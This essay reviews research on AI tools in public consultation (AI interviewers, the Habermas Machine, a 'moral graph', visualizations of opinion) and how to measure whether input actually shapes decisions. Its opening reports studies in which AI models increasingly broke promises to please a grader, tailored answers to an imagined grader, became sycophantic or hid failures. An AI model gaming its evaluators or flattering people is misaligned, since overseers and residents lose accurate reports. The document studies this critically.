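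| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in it. On average across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training went on. Its choices between parties that were not grading it changed comparatively little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

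The o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, so these figures don't describe the model the public used. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report of signs of the habit in early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their answers to it.

If the habit carries over to consultations, a city could get an approval-seeking interviewer without training one. It might buy a general-purpose model and mention in the instructions that residents will rate each conversation, and the model could then work out what they would like to hear. This is a guess, because the graders in the study mostly scored tasks such as coding, and nobody tested whether the models treat residents who rate them the way they treat graders.

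### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system that trains on people's approval in a political setting is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is designed to write a statement that a whole group will endorse, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

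Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts 16 candidate statements. A second, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank them. The machine combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election and shows the group the winner. It can repeat the process to produce several statements, which the members rank themselves. They write criticisms of the top-ranked statement, and the machine drafts revised versions for them to rank.

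The reward model learned from participants' rankings of earlier statements. The researchers split these rankings into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, in which each statement has a score r for each person. The chance that the person prefers statement A to statement B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a lead of 1 it is about 73%. The machine therefore predicts endorsement and uses that prediction to choose its output.

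Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they had no round of criticism to work with. After using the machine, groups moved about 8 percentage points closer to agreement on average, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who mirrored the UK population.

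A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, but found no significant difference in whether they summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Participants' preference for the machine's statements is therefore weak evidence that they represented their opinions more faithfully.

One of the experiments comes close to measuring responsiveness. In it, 245 people wrote criticisms and then ranked new statements, some from a version of the machine that had received the criticisms and some from a version that had not. They gave higher rankings to statements from the version that had received them. In the main experiments, revised statements also gave minority opinions a weight of 0.36, more than the minorities' average share of 29% of a group.

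Approval worked better as a training signal here than it would in the bus consultation because the machine controlled the text people were rating, and they could read it. Using their criticisms was one way to win their endorsement, so the score rewarded it. In the model's terms, D was the statement itself, and dD/dθ was not zero. No council had to act on any of these statements, so the experiments don't measure influence on decisions.

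Critics doubt that endorsement is the right goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's legitimacy rests entirely on producing agreement. Participants only write twice and rate twice, always alone, and they can't conclude that their positions are irreconcilable. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, in the CACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation*, warns of an "illusion of consensus," in which people agree on wording without addressing the real conflict. He adds that people may question a statement less if they think a machine is neutral. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a machine can generate.

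The developers, Tessler and colleagues, have answered some of this by pointing out that a statement can record a settled disagreement. Their follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, describes the statements as proposals that participants can still reject. Palomo Hernández therefore goes too far when he claims that the design leaves no room for irreconcilable views. His complaint that the machine simply maximizes total preference satisfaction also fits a 2022 predecessor better than the current version, which combines rankings.

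A more serious problem, which the developers concede, is that optimizing for endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements. For the bus route, one might be that residents value affordable transport and recognize the need to spend public money carefully. Nearly all 1,000 consultees could endorse this, and so could the council, but it couldn't influence the council's decision because it is compatible with closing the route, keeping it, or keeping only the late buses.

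Approval is also less informative in large groups. Five people can compare a statement with what each of them thinks, but nobody in a group of 1,000 can check it against 999 other opinions. The follow-up paper suggests dividing the residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if the tables were random, only about a third of them would include any of the 40 hospital workers, usually just one. That worker would have to persuade nine people who don't work nights to include her argument, and it would then have to be kept in both rounds of merging.

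### The moral graph

Another project used AI interviews to ask the public how AI should behave. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman recruited 500 people who mirrored the US population by age, sex and politics. A chatbot asked them what an AI should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. It turned each person's answers into a "values card," which the person could edit until satisfied.

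A language model then wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether the character had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that scores a value higher when its incoming links are from other high-scoring values.

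Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed participants their own value between two neighbors, one voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. The paper's abstract presents this as 89% of people finding the final graph fair, but each participant was asked about only one of the 85 values and its neighbors.

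The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because people are likely to feel well represented by a card they edited themselves. Still, the process may well deserve some of that approval. Anyone can trace a winning value back to the individual input behind it, so researchers can compare felt influence with actual influence on the graph. The value that women with experience of the abortion question expressed most often rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, though it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. A consultation that worked this way might give the 40 hospital workers a better chance than one that lists the most common themes.

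All the evidence of legitimacy comes from surveys of participants. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether people thought the right group had taken part, or what the public would think of AI models trained on the graph. They had not yet finished training such a model, so participants rated the process before it could affect anything outside it, as residents do when they answer a survey the morning after their interview.

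The researchers also compared their method with an existing one by asking each method's participants to rate it, and theirs scored higher on every relevant question. This is a reasonable first test, but public bodies that chose methods mainly by such ratings would be doing the same thing as a city that picks its vendor by satisfaction scores.

### How much of this is prediction

None of this research tested a consultation system in public use, so the risk that one could learn to raise satisfaction instead of influence is still a prediction. It is based on separate findings. Students felt more fairly treated when they could comment on a goal, even though it never changed. AI interviews have made people feel heard, and chatbots trained on ratings have become sycophantic or, in simulation, hidden their failures. Researchers have not tested these effects together with real residents and a real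 decision.

Consulting bodies may not give satisfaction scores that much influence, and this is the least certain part of the argument. The F1 scores for the UK government's Consult, for example, did not include residents' ratings. The pressure to raise felt legitimacy would begin when a city adds an AI interviewer or letter writer, surveys the people who used it, and uses the results to adjust the software or decide whether to renew the contract.

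Residents may also be harder to please than simulated users. If they mark down letters that sound too good to be true, their ratings would favor honesty. A city that already runs A/B tests could check this with little extra work. Before each test, an official who knows the case could note which letter claims residents had more influence than the record supports. After a few dozen tests, the city would know whether those letters tend to win.

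## Experiments on AI tools and the feeling of being heard

Researchers have tested parts of such a system on real people, but not on decisions that a public body then carried out. In the most detailed of these experiments, Fulay and colleagues examined whether AI can help people accept a decision that goes against them. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent.

### A vote that everyone lost

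The researchers recruited 181 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to vote on three proposals about work. The proposals were to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to have companies strongly favor domestic applicants over foreign ones.

Of the 181 participants, 90 first talked aloud with an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes. It asked about their childhood, an important relationship and their job before turning to the three topics, and it followed up on their answers. They voted a week later. The other 91 participants only voted.

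After voting, about half of each group also used a visualization of other participants' views before seeing the result, while the rest went straight to the result. A language model had used the interviews to predict how strongly each speaker would support each proposal, and it correctly classified 82% of them as supporters or opponents. The visualization showed interviewees as small figures on a chart, with supporters toward the right and opponents toward the left. Those who used it had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could listen to clips of those people describing their experiences. On average they opened four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

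The result was simulated and always went against the participant. The software told people who voted for the $30 minimum wage that it had failed, and told people who voted against it that it had passed. Fulay and colleagues wanted everyone to lose because people examine a procedure most closely when they dislike the outcome, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review had found.

The researchers made the crowd on the screen fit the result by choosing which interviewees to show. They didn't change people's predicted positions, because these might then have clashed with what the same people said in their recordings. From a single pool of genuine interviews, they drew two crowds. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw one whose average support for it was 41 out of 100, and opponents saw one whose average was 63.

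### What the interview and the visualization changed

The table shows how much higher each group's answers were than those of people who had neither an interview nor the visualization. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.51 puts a typical person above about 70% of the comparison group. The last column is the sum of the separate effects and the estimated interaction between them.

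| | Interview only | Visualization only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Trusted the process | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understood the decisions | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Willing to comply | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Of these four outcomes, the interview clearly affected only the feeling of being heard. It raised agreement with "I felt heard during this process" by almost two points on a seven-point scale, whereas the visualization raised it by about a tenth of a point. The visualization mainly raised trust and understanding. Its effects on feeling heard overall and on willingness to comply were weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (both p = 0.06). In Esaiasson and colleagues' experiments in Sweden, procedures similarly changed how fair a decision felt more easily than whether people accepted it.

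People who had been interviewed felt more heard, but they were no more likely to think that the proposals reflected their opinions. The question about this was badly worded, but the interviewees had good reason for doubt. The voting screen told everyone that an AI model had generated the proposals from participants' interviews, yet the interview script already contained a question about a $30 minimum wage, so at least that figure can't have come from the participants.

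The visualization added about one and a half points to people's agreement that they had a strong understanding of how participants' opinions and experiences had informed the decisions. This is the oddest result, because those opinions and experiences had not informed the decisions at all. The visualization also added about a point to agreement that "my input was valuable in this process," even among people whose only input was a vote that the software contradicted.

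Fulay and colleagues interviewed some participants afterwards, and a few had been suspicious. One who had not seen the visualization called the process a black box and said, "it's rigged." Another had seen it and wondered whether the vote percentages were real. Hearing their own recording among the profiles convinced this participant that the other people were real too. The people were real but the percentages were not, so a genuine recording had helped to dispel a correct suspicion. A participant who had neither tool said that "with a percentage, I would have believed it more."

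A city could do the same thing without inventing residents. Suppose it builds a similar display for the bus route and fills it with 100 real submissions, most of them from people who favor the closure. Any of the 600 objectors could check a profile and find that it belongs to a real neighbor. To discover that the selection was skewed, they would have to know how the city picked those 100 from the 1,000.

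### Why the interview reduced the gain in trust

People who used only the visualization gained 0.71 standard deviations of trust in the process. Among those who had also given an interview, the visualization added only about 0.18 (the estimated interaction was −0.53). People who used both tools trusted the process less than those who used only the visualization.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that the people they had interviewed felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when they lost. This resembles the frustration effect Folger described. Someone who has spent 45 minutes explaining her working life has more reason to ask what became of her answers than someone who clicked a six-point scale. One participant who had used both tools compared the experience with real elections, in which people read up on policies and vote and then "it felt like none of it even mattered."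 Others were troubled that they could not tell whether anyone had opened their profile.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The interviewees had agreed to return after a week, while the researchers recruited the others separately, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical controls missed. The 90% confidence interval for the interaction runs from −0.95 to −0.11, so the interview may have removed nearly all of the gain in trust or only a little.

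If the explanation is right, an AI interviewer is risky for a city that doesn't intend to use the answers, because residents would feel heard after the interview and then look harder at the decision. If the city surveyed them the next morning, it would learn that they felt heard but miss their later scrutiny of the decision. Fulay and colleagues studied only people who lost, so their results can't show whether interviewees who win trust the process more.

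### Reading what other residents said

Yan and colleagues used real council comments instead of a simulated vote. The 72 residents who tried their tool, VoicesView, felt more heard afterward but were hardly more convinced that commenters can influence the council. On the question about influence, 13 people gave a higher rating than before and 13 gave a lower one, so participants hadn't simply become more positive about everything.

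Participants spent a median of about seven minutes actively using the tool. It retrieved ten comments on an issue and summarized them, with links to the text and video of each. The researchers didn't ask people to look for anything in particular. They sent the second survey two days later, so the change outlasted the session, but nobody knows whether it would last for months.

The full statement about being heard was "I feel that my voice is heard in local government decisions that affect me." It is about decisions, which the tool didn't cover, but more people may have agreed with the statement just because they saw neighbors raise familiar concerns.

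These changes are hard to interpret without a comparison group. The share of participants who knew their city's rule on public comments rose from 53% to 74%, which Yan and colleagues count among the tool's benefits. But every participant read the correct rule in the first survey, right after answering a question about it, so some may simply have remembered it. The same message included a reminder that the council invites residents to speak, which may be enough to make a procedure feel fairer to some people.

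The feeling of being heard may have increased less among residents whose priorities differed most from those they thought their community held. It rose by 0.18 points on the five-point scale among these 17 people and by 0.38 among the other 55. The groups are too small to rule out chance, but the difference makes sense because people with unusual concerns are less likely to find a neighbor voicing them. The 40 hospital workers might have the same experience.

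When the researchers asked what a future tool should offer, 14 of the 72 participants wanted information about the council's decisions and follow-through. One wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions." Only requests for information about local issues (23 people) and for accurate, well-sourced information (15) were more common. Participants could thus feel better heard and still notice that the most important part of the record, what the council decided and did, was missing.

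### When people learn that AI wrote the reply

Most research on AI and feeling heard concerns personal troubles, not politics. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had participants describe a complicated situation in their lives and gave each of them a reply. Either a person or an AI wrote each reply, and the label on it sometimes named the wrong one. This let the researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of who participants believed had written them.

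The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, as Yin and colleagues also found. The two effects roughly canceled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which discusses the experiment, reports that people felt equally heard by the AI and the human writers when the labels were accurate.

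Later studies have replicated the label effect. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) summarizes nine studies by Rubin, Perry and colleagues with more than 6,000 participants. People found the same kind of AI-generated message more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent it.

In one experiment, participants rated replies by physicians and by ChatGPT to medical questions from an online forum, while the researchers varied whom they named as the writer. ChatGPT's replies scored higher for empathy on average (3.25 against 2.60), and so did replies that participants attributed to a physician. The two effects added up, and *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports that the highest ratings went to chatbot replies that participants believed a physician had written.

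The equivalent for a city would be a letter that AI writes and a councillor signs. If the pattern carries over, that letter would make residents feel more heard than either a letter labelled as AI-written or one the councillor wrote. A/B testing letters on residents would then lead the city to hide the AI's role.

People's ratings also differ from their choices. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) repeatedly asked participants to choose between two truthfully labeled decks of cards, one marked "HUMAN" and the other "AI." Across four studies, participants preferred human replies but rated the AI's replies as better and more effective at making them feel heard. Undergraduates wrote the human replies in the first two studies, which set a modest standard, but the third used replies that earlier researchers had selected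 for quality, some written by trained crisis responders. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, adds that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

An AI label does not always count against a reply. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) describes six studies with 3,341 employed US adults who received support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark. People worried less about what an AI would think of them. They also expected little empathy from it, so its support was more likely to exceed their expectations. Some participants in Fulay and colleagues' experiment also found the AI interviewer easier to talk to than a person who might judge them. A resident who is embarrassed that she can't afford a taxi might be more willing to tell software than a person.

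In all of these studies, the writer of the reply had no power over the participant's problem. Feeling heard meant feeling that someone or something had understood and valued what one said. A resident who writes to the city also wants the council to take her argument into account. Accurately labelling the city's reply as AI-written would disclose who wrote it, but not whether any councillor had seen her submission.

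### People who stay away

Another weakness of most experiments on AI tools is that they study people who have already agreed to take part. Consultations are voluntary, so AI could deter residents from taking part before they have a chance to feel heard.

In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 German adults. Each respondent read six short descriptions of tasks in an online discussion, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. In three of them, chosen at random, AI tools did the work, and in the other three, humans did. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

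| | Human does the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect a good discussion | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the difference an AI penalty. Among the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one AI version, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it or tended to credit it with human qualities such as a sense of humor. General attitudes to technology made no detectable difference.

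Respondents read only brief descriptions, and it is easier to say you would take part than to do it. But if turnout fell in the same proportion, by about 16%, a bus consultation that would have drawn 1,000 people would draw about 840, and the missing people would mostly be those uneasy about AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" that differs from the familiar divides by education and income. A survey of satisfaction with the AI interviewer would reach only people who had agreed to talk to it, so the score could rise because the residents most likely to dislike it had not taken part.

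The penalty varies in strength. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans to judge how officials choose sites for wind turbines, either on their own or with support from AI. Ratings of the quality of the procedure and its results did not detectably differ, but respondents rated the human-only version slightly higher on input legitimacy. This concerns whether a decision takes citizens' views into account, which a consultation is supposed to ensure.

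### The case for losers' consent

The work of Fulay and colleagues rests on a serious argument for tools like theirs. Any decision a city makes about a bus route will disappoint some residents. If the losing side refused to accept every such decision, the city couldn't settle anything. Their acceptance benefits all residents, including those who did nothing to bring it about, and in this sense losers' consent is a public good. A tool that helps people live with a fair decision is therefore useful even if it doesn't change the decision.

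On this argument, a consultation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the plan. The city may have sound reasons for closing the route, and residents who understand those reasons are better off than residents who suspect corruption. Hearing from people on the other side can also help. In the experiment, the visualization raised participants' respect for one another and their sense that their opponents were rational by 0.58 standard deviations each, with no clear effect on their policy positions.

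But the argument assumes that the decision was made roughly the way the losers think it was. A resident who accepts the closure because she believes the council weighed her evidence has consented to a procedure in which councils weigh evidence. If the council never saw her submission, that procedure didn't take place, and the city has only her acquiescence, which is weaker than consent.

The experiment itself makes it possible to separate true grounds for acceptance from false ones.

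| What participants had reason to believe | Was it true? |
|---|---|
| People who disagreed with them had real experiences behind their views | Yes, the recordings were genuine |
| The people on the screen were a fair picture of all interviewees | No, the researchers picked them to match the result |
| The decision followed a majority vote | No, the software announced the opposite of each participant's vote |
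| Participants' experiences had informed the decision | No |

The gain in respect depends mainly on the first row, and a city could pursue it honestly by letting objectors and supporters hear from each other. The gain in trust is different because there was no real vote to trust. The visualization still raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes" by about one and a half points on the seven-point scale. Some of that gain might have remained with a real vote and an unselected crowd, but Fulay and colleagues had no such comparison group, so their results can't show how much.

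Simulating a decision is reasonable in a laboratory, where researchers need everyone to face the same disappointment. But a public body would be mistaken to treat the result as evidence that the trust the tool produces is deserved. The same display raised trust among people who heard that a proposal had passed and people who heard that it had failed, so it could raise trust in a city whether or not the city had listened.

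A reasonable test is whether people would still accept the decision after learning how the city really made it. For the bus closure, the city could send its usual letter to a random half of the disappointed residents, and send the other half the same letter with the record, including the date of the draft plan, a list of what the council had read, and any changes the council made afterwards. If acceptance is lower in the second half, the usual letter probably works partly because residents believe things that the record contradicts. If acceptance is higher, the city has been listening better than residents realized.

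The result would need careful interpretation, because a long record might confuse people or draw attention to mistakes unrelated to the consultation. But the studies of AI labels already apply the same idea to a single fact, whether the writer was an AI or a human. People felt as well heard by an openly labeled AI as by a human, so at least some of the benefit remained when they knew the truth. Students in Lind and colleagues' study also rated a procedure as fairer when they could comment on a goal they knew was final. No experiment described here tested how people who lost a real decision react when they are told how much their own submissions counted.

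Calm that rests on a mistake has value for a while, but it also stops people from correcting the decision. One participant in Fulay and colleagues' study said they would honor a result they disliked and still felt free to protest and write letters. To use that freedom well, people have to know why they lost. If the city's display persuades the nurse that most residents oppose the late buses, she will spend her time trying to win over her neighbors, when she needs to show the council the evidence about midnight shifts, which it has never seen.

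## What counts as a real response, and how to trace input into a decision

A council can be responsive to consultees and still close a bus route that most of them want to keep. But a council that never read the objections can publish the same decision as one that weighed them, so telling the two apart requires evidence of how each council reached its decision.

Counting comments can't show whether decision-makers considered them with an open mind. For example, the council that accredits US law schools recently decided to repeal Standard 206, its rule on diversity, although most commenters had asked it not to. In *Do Notice and Comment Periods’ Data Influence Policy Decisions* (2026), the Stanford law professor Richard Thompson Ford acknowledges that the arguments for keeping the rule may have failed to persuade the council, but he suspects that most members had already made up their minds.

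### Listening, explaining and adapting

*Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2017) divides responsiveness into three kinds of action. Politicians listen when they take steps to learn what citizens think and want. They explain when they give a credible justification for their decision. They adapt when they move the decision toward majority opinion.

Under this division, a council that refuses a request and says why can still count as responsive. But a council can do any of the three without the submissions making a difference. It can read every one and carry on as planned, justify the closure with reasons its staff wrote beforehand, or side with the majority because a state grant pays for the route. The definition of adapting is also too narrow for a consultation. The hospital workers are only 40 of the 1,000 consultees, so a council that keeps the late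 buses because of their evidence isn't following the majority. It makes more sense to count any change a submission caused, however few people made the point.

Esaiasson and colleagues tested the three actions on 975 Swedish adults, who read about an imaginary decision on whether to let more immigrants stay permanently. Reading that politicians had listened raised people's willingness to comply by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Getting the decision they wanted raised it by 3.1 points. Whether the decision matched majority opinion made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for what each person wanted.

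So listening seems to matter even to people who lose. But in the text participants read, the main sign of listening was politicians saying they had followed the debate closely, and a council that had read nothing could say the same. The experiment therefore shows what a believable claim to have listened can achieve.

The researchers also followed a real dispute in a Swedish municipality of 34,000 people, where the council planned to reorganize its schools to save money. After parents protested for months, the council settled on a plan that affected fewer schools. Of the 214 protesting parents surveyed, 95% had disliked the original plan, and 47% were satisfied with the compromise. Although they had all watched the same process, satisfied parents rated the council 1.7 points more responsive on the 0-to-10 scale than dissatisfied parents who had given it similar ratings before the decision.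 A researcher would have to study the plans, rather than the parents' ratings, to find out how responsive the council had really been.

### Reasoned refusals

In a reasoned refusal, the decision-maker declines to follow a submission and answers its actual argument. The hospital workers argue that their shifts end at midnight, that they have no other way home, and that daily passenger totals hide their journeys.

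A good refusal letter might tell the nurse that the council checked with the hospital and confirmed that 40 staff finish at midnight. It would explain that keeping the late buses would cost $180,000 a year for about 8,000 journeys, or $22.50 each, and that the council has decided to spend the money on school transport instead. It would also admit that the council knows of no other way for her to get home. The letter is harsh, but it shows that the council understood her argument and explains what the council weighed it against. She can also check and dispute the figures.

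A bad refusal might thank her for her moving account of walking home in the dark, assure her that the council takes accessibility seriously, and then explain that the route carries too few passengers a day to justify its cost. This letter is kinder and repeats more of what she wrote, but its reason is the daily passenger total, which she had said was misleading. The council could give the same reason in reply to almost any objection to the closure, which is good evidence that nobody chose it to answer hers.

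US courts similarly require federal agencies to respond to significant comments, though agencies remain free to disagree with them. The Administrative Procedure Act's text on this duty is sparse, and Levin describes in an essay how courts and agencies have filled it out over eight decades.

A long reply doesn't mean that a comment had much effect. In *When Will They Listen*, Shapiro found that agencies answered comments about a rule's legal basis in much more detail than they answered other comments, but rarely changed their policy in response. Agencies have reason to answer legal comments carefully, because a judge may later read the answers.

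Language models make convincing refusals easy to produce. A city could give its software a final decision and have it write 1,000 letters, each with an apt reply to one resident's argument. The stated reasons would vary with the submissions, as they should, even though no councillor had considered the arguments or the replies. A refusal is good evidence of responsiveness only if the decision-makers had its reasons in front of them when they decided. Researchers should therefore look for those reasons in minutes and briefing papers from before the vote, and give less weight to letters written after it.

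### Tracing proposals step by step

To trace input into a decision, a researcher starts with the plan as it stood before anyone commented. For the bus route, that means the earliest draft in the city's files, with its date.

Next, the researcher should list what consultees proposed, working from the submissions themselves because the city's summary may have omitted some proposals. Each distinct proposal is listed once, however many people made it. A submission that asks for three things therefore adds at most three entries.

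The researcher then codes each proposal as adopted, modified or rejected. Borderline cases need a written rule, and it helps to have two people code the proposals separately and compare their answers.

The researcher then compares the draft with the final text, line by line. This can reveal changes that the city's replies don't mention. It also reveals changes that no consultee asked for, which give an idea of how much the city revises its plans for its own reasons.

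The last step is to look for links between specific proposals and specific changes. A link might be a reply that credits a submission, a note in the minutes, or a distinctive phrase that appears in a submission and the final plan but not in the draft.

How a researcher codes a proposal can depend on whether they count promises or results. In 2020 France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, an assembly of 150 people drawn by lottery, made 149 proposals, and President Emmanuel Macron accepted all but three. One that he accepted was to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A researcher who counted promises would code this proposal as adopted, even though the law modified it.

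### Three formulas

Suppose consultees made A proposals that the city adopted, M that it modified and R that it rejected. Uptake is the share that appear in the final decision, in full or in part:

uptake = (A + M) ÷ (A + M + R)

This formula treats a new bench and a new bus service as equals. To correct for that, the researcher can give each proposal i a weight wᵢ for its importance and a score aᵢ, which is 1 if the city adopted it, 0.5 if it modified it and 0 if it rejected it:

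weighted uptake = Σ wᵢaᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

A third formula covers the proposals that failed:

share of reasoned refusals = refusals that answer the argument made ÷ R

Suppose the bus consultation produced ten proposals.

| Proposal | What the city did | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Six small requests, such as larger print on timetables | Adopted all six | 1 each |
| Delay the closure by six months | Delayed it by three | 4 |
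| Keep the whole route | Refused and answered the argument | 10 |
| Keep only the late buses | Refused with a general statement | 10 |
| Pay for taxis after midnight | Refused with a general statement | 5 |

Uptake is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. Weighted uptake is (6 + 2) ÷ 35, or about 23%. The city gave a reasoned refusal to one (33%) of the three proposals it rejected. It could truthfully say it acted on 70% of residents' proposals, even though it closed the route and left the hospital workers without a way home.

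The weights are a matter of judgment, and a city that chose them after its decision could favor the proposals it had adopted. If it weighted proposals by their number of supporters, the score would resemble a vote, and 40 hospital workers would count for little beside 600 objectors. It would be better if someone who doesn't yet know the decision set the weights, based on how much each proposal would change people's lives.

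### What happened to 611 Spanish proposals

In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues applied this kind of coding to local government in Spain. They sampled 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes that ran in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. The processes included strategic plans, advisory councils and participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend a set amount of public money.

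In 2014 the researchers tried to find out what had happened to each proposal, using official documents, press reports, participants' blogs and 162 interviews with officials, politicians, participants and others. They counted a council's agreement only if the council had acted on it. If residents had asked for an activity on weekdays and the council offered it only at weekends, they coded the proposal as modified. They excluded cases in which key informants contradicted each other. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith discuss the difficulties of this work in a separate paper.

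Councils fully implemented 36% of the 555 proposals whose fate the researchers could establish reliably. The rest divided almost equally between those that councils modified or partly implemented and those that they rejected or never carried out. Councils therefore took up about 68% in full or in part, much more than people would expect from the common suspicion that councils ignore such proposals.

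But some kinds of proposal did far better than others. The researchers estimated the chance of full implementation while holding other factors constant.

| Factor | Chance if present | Chance if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Full support from both governing politicians and civil servants | 46% | 17% |
| Low cost (compared with high cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Funding from outside the municipality | 49% | 31% |
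| No challenge to existing policy or practice | 42% | 26% |
| Origin in a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |
| Process with facilitators, outside consultants and good information (compared with none of these) | 45% | 24% |

A municipality's size, average income and past experience with participation made no detectable difference, and neither did having an official participation plan. Participatory budgets probably did well partly because councils had set the money aside before anyone made a proposal.

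Font and colleagues conclude that councils cherry-pick proposals that are cheap and that they already like. The pattern is clear, though faulty memory may account for part of it. The researchers relied partly on interviews held years later, and officials who knew which proposals had succeeded may have recalled supporting them all along. The sample probably also makes councils look better than they are, because badly run processes often leave no documents to trace.

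Councils can reasonably choose cheap and popular proposals first, especially when money is short, so a high uptake figure may mostly reflect how modest people's requests were. Font and colleagues did not examine the reasons councils gave for rejecting proposals, so their figures can't show how many of the failures were reasoned refusals.

### How much US rules change

US federal rulemaking is well suited to tracing because agencies publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. Recent studies break each rule into separate requirements, such as an order to inspect a piece of equipment, and check what happened to each one. Their results are very different even at this first step, which doesn't yet take the comments into account.

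Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules and found that 32% of the proposed requirements survived in recognizable form. The *DOCKET* project compared the two versions in 6,954 rulemakings and put the figure at 57%. Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded* (2026) studied 29 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings. Their software matched 98% of the proposed requirements to something in the final rule, about half of them unchanged.

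The studies cover different rules, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how they match old text with new. Leahey's software matches sentences with similar structure, so a requirement that an agency heavily rewrote can count as removed, as Leahey acknowledges. Fan and Yao's software counts a fairly loose resemblance as a match. When they required matches to be in the same numbered section, the share of requirements counted as modified rose from 27% to 62%, because the EPA often renumbers its rules.

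Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a change matters. If a city's draft plan says that late buses "will" run and the final plan says that they "may" run, that one-word change removes the guarantee. Fan and Yao checked their software on 116 requirements that had drawn many comments and had changed in some way. Two people, without seeing the software's labels, judged whether a company would have to behave differently under the final version. The software had classed 58 of the changes as mere editing, but only 15 remained in that class after the check. A researcher who trusted the software would have missed nearly half of the real changes among the 116.

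### Tracing comments with language models

Hundreds of thousands of comments and thousands of requirements are too many to match by hand, so Fan and Yao had a language model decide whether each comment addressed a particular requirement and whether it was for or against it. In a check of 100 pairs, the model's decisions agreed well with human readers' decisions. Among 70,075 comments, the model found ones that addressed 684 of the EPA's 12,243 proposed requirements (5.6%).

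The EPA revised 69% of the requirements that drew at least five commenters and 52% of the rest. Comments may not explain this gap, because controversial rules may both attract more comments and change more for other reasons. Comparing requirements within the same rule is fairer. In that comparison, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for requirements with at least five commenters (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87), so comments may have made a substantial difference or none.

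Opposition didn't seem to have more effect than support. The EPA revised 62% of requirements that had at least one opponent and 68% of those that had at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be chance. Some requirements had both, which makes the comparison less clear, but it gives no sign that the agency was simply counting objections.

The most useful figure in the study may be 52%, the share of requirements with few or no comments that the EPA changed. From Fan and Yao's totals, at least 89% of all revisions were to requirements that the software had linked to no comment. The true share is probably lower, because many organizations submit their comments as attachments, and the researchers recovered only a sample of those. But an agency clearly revises a lot on its own initiative, or in response to people who don't use the comment process.

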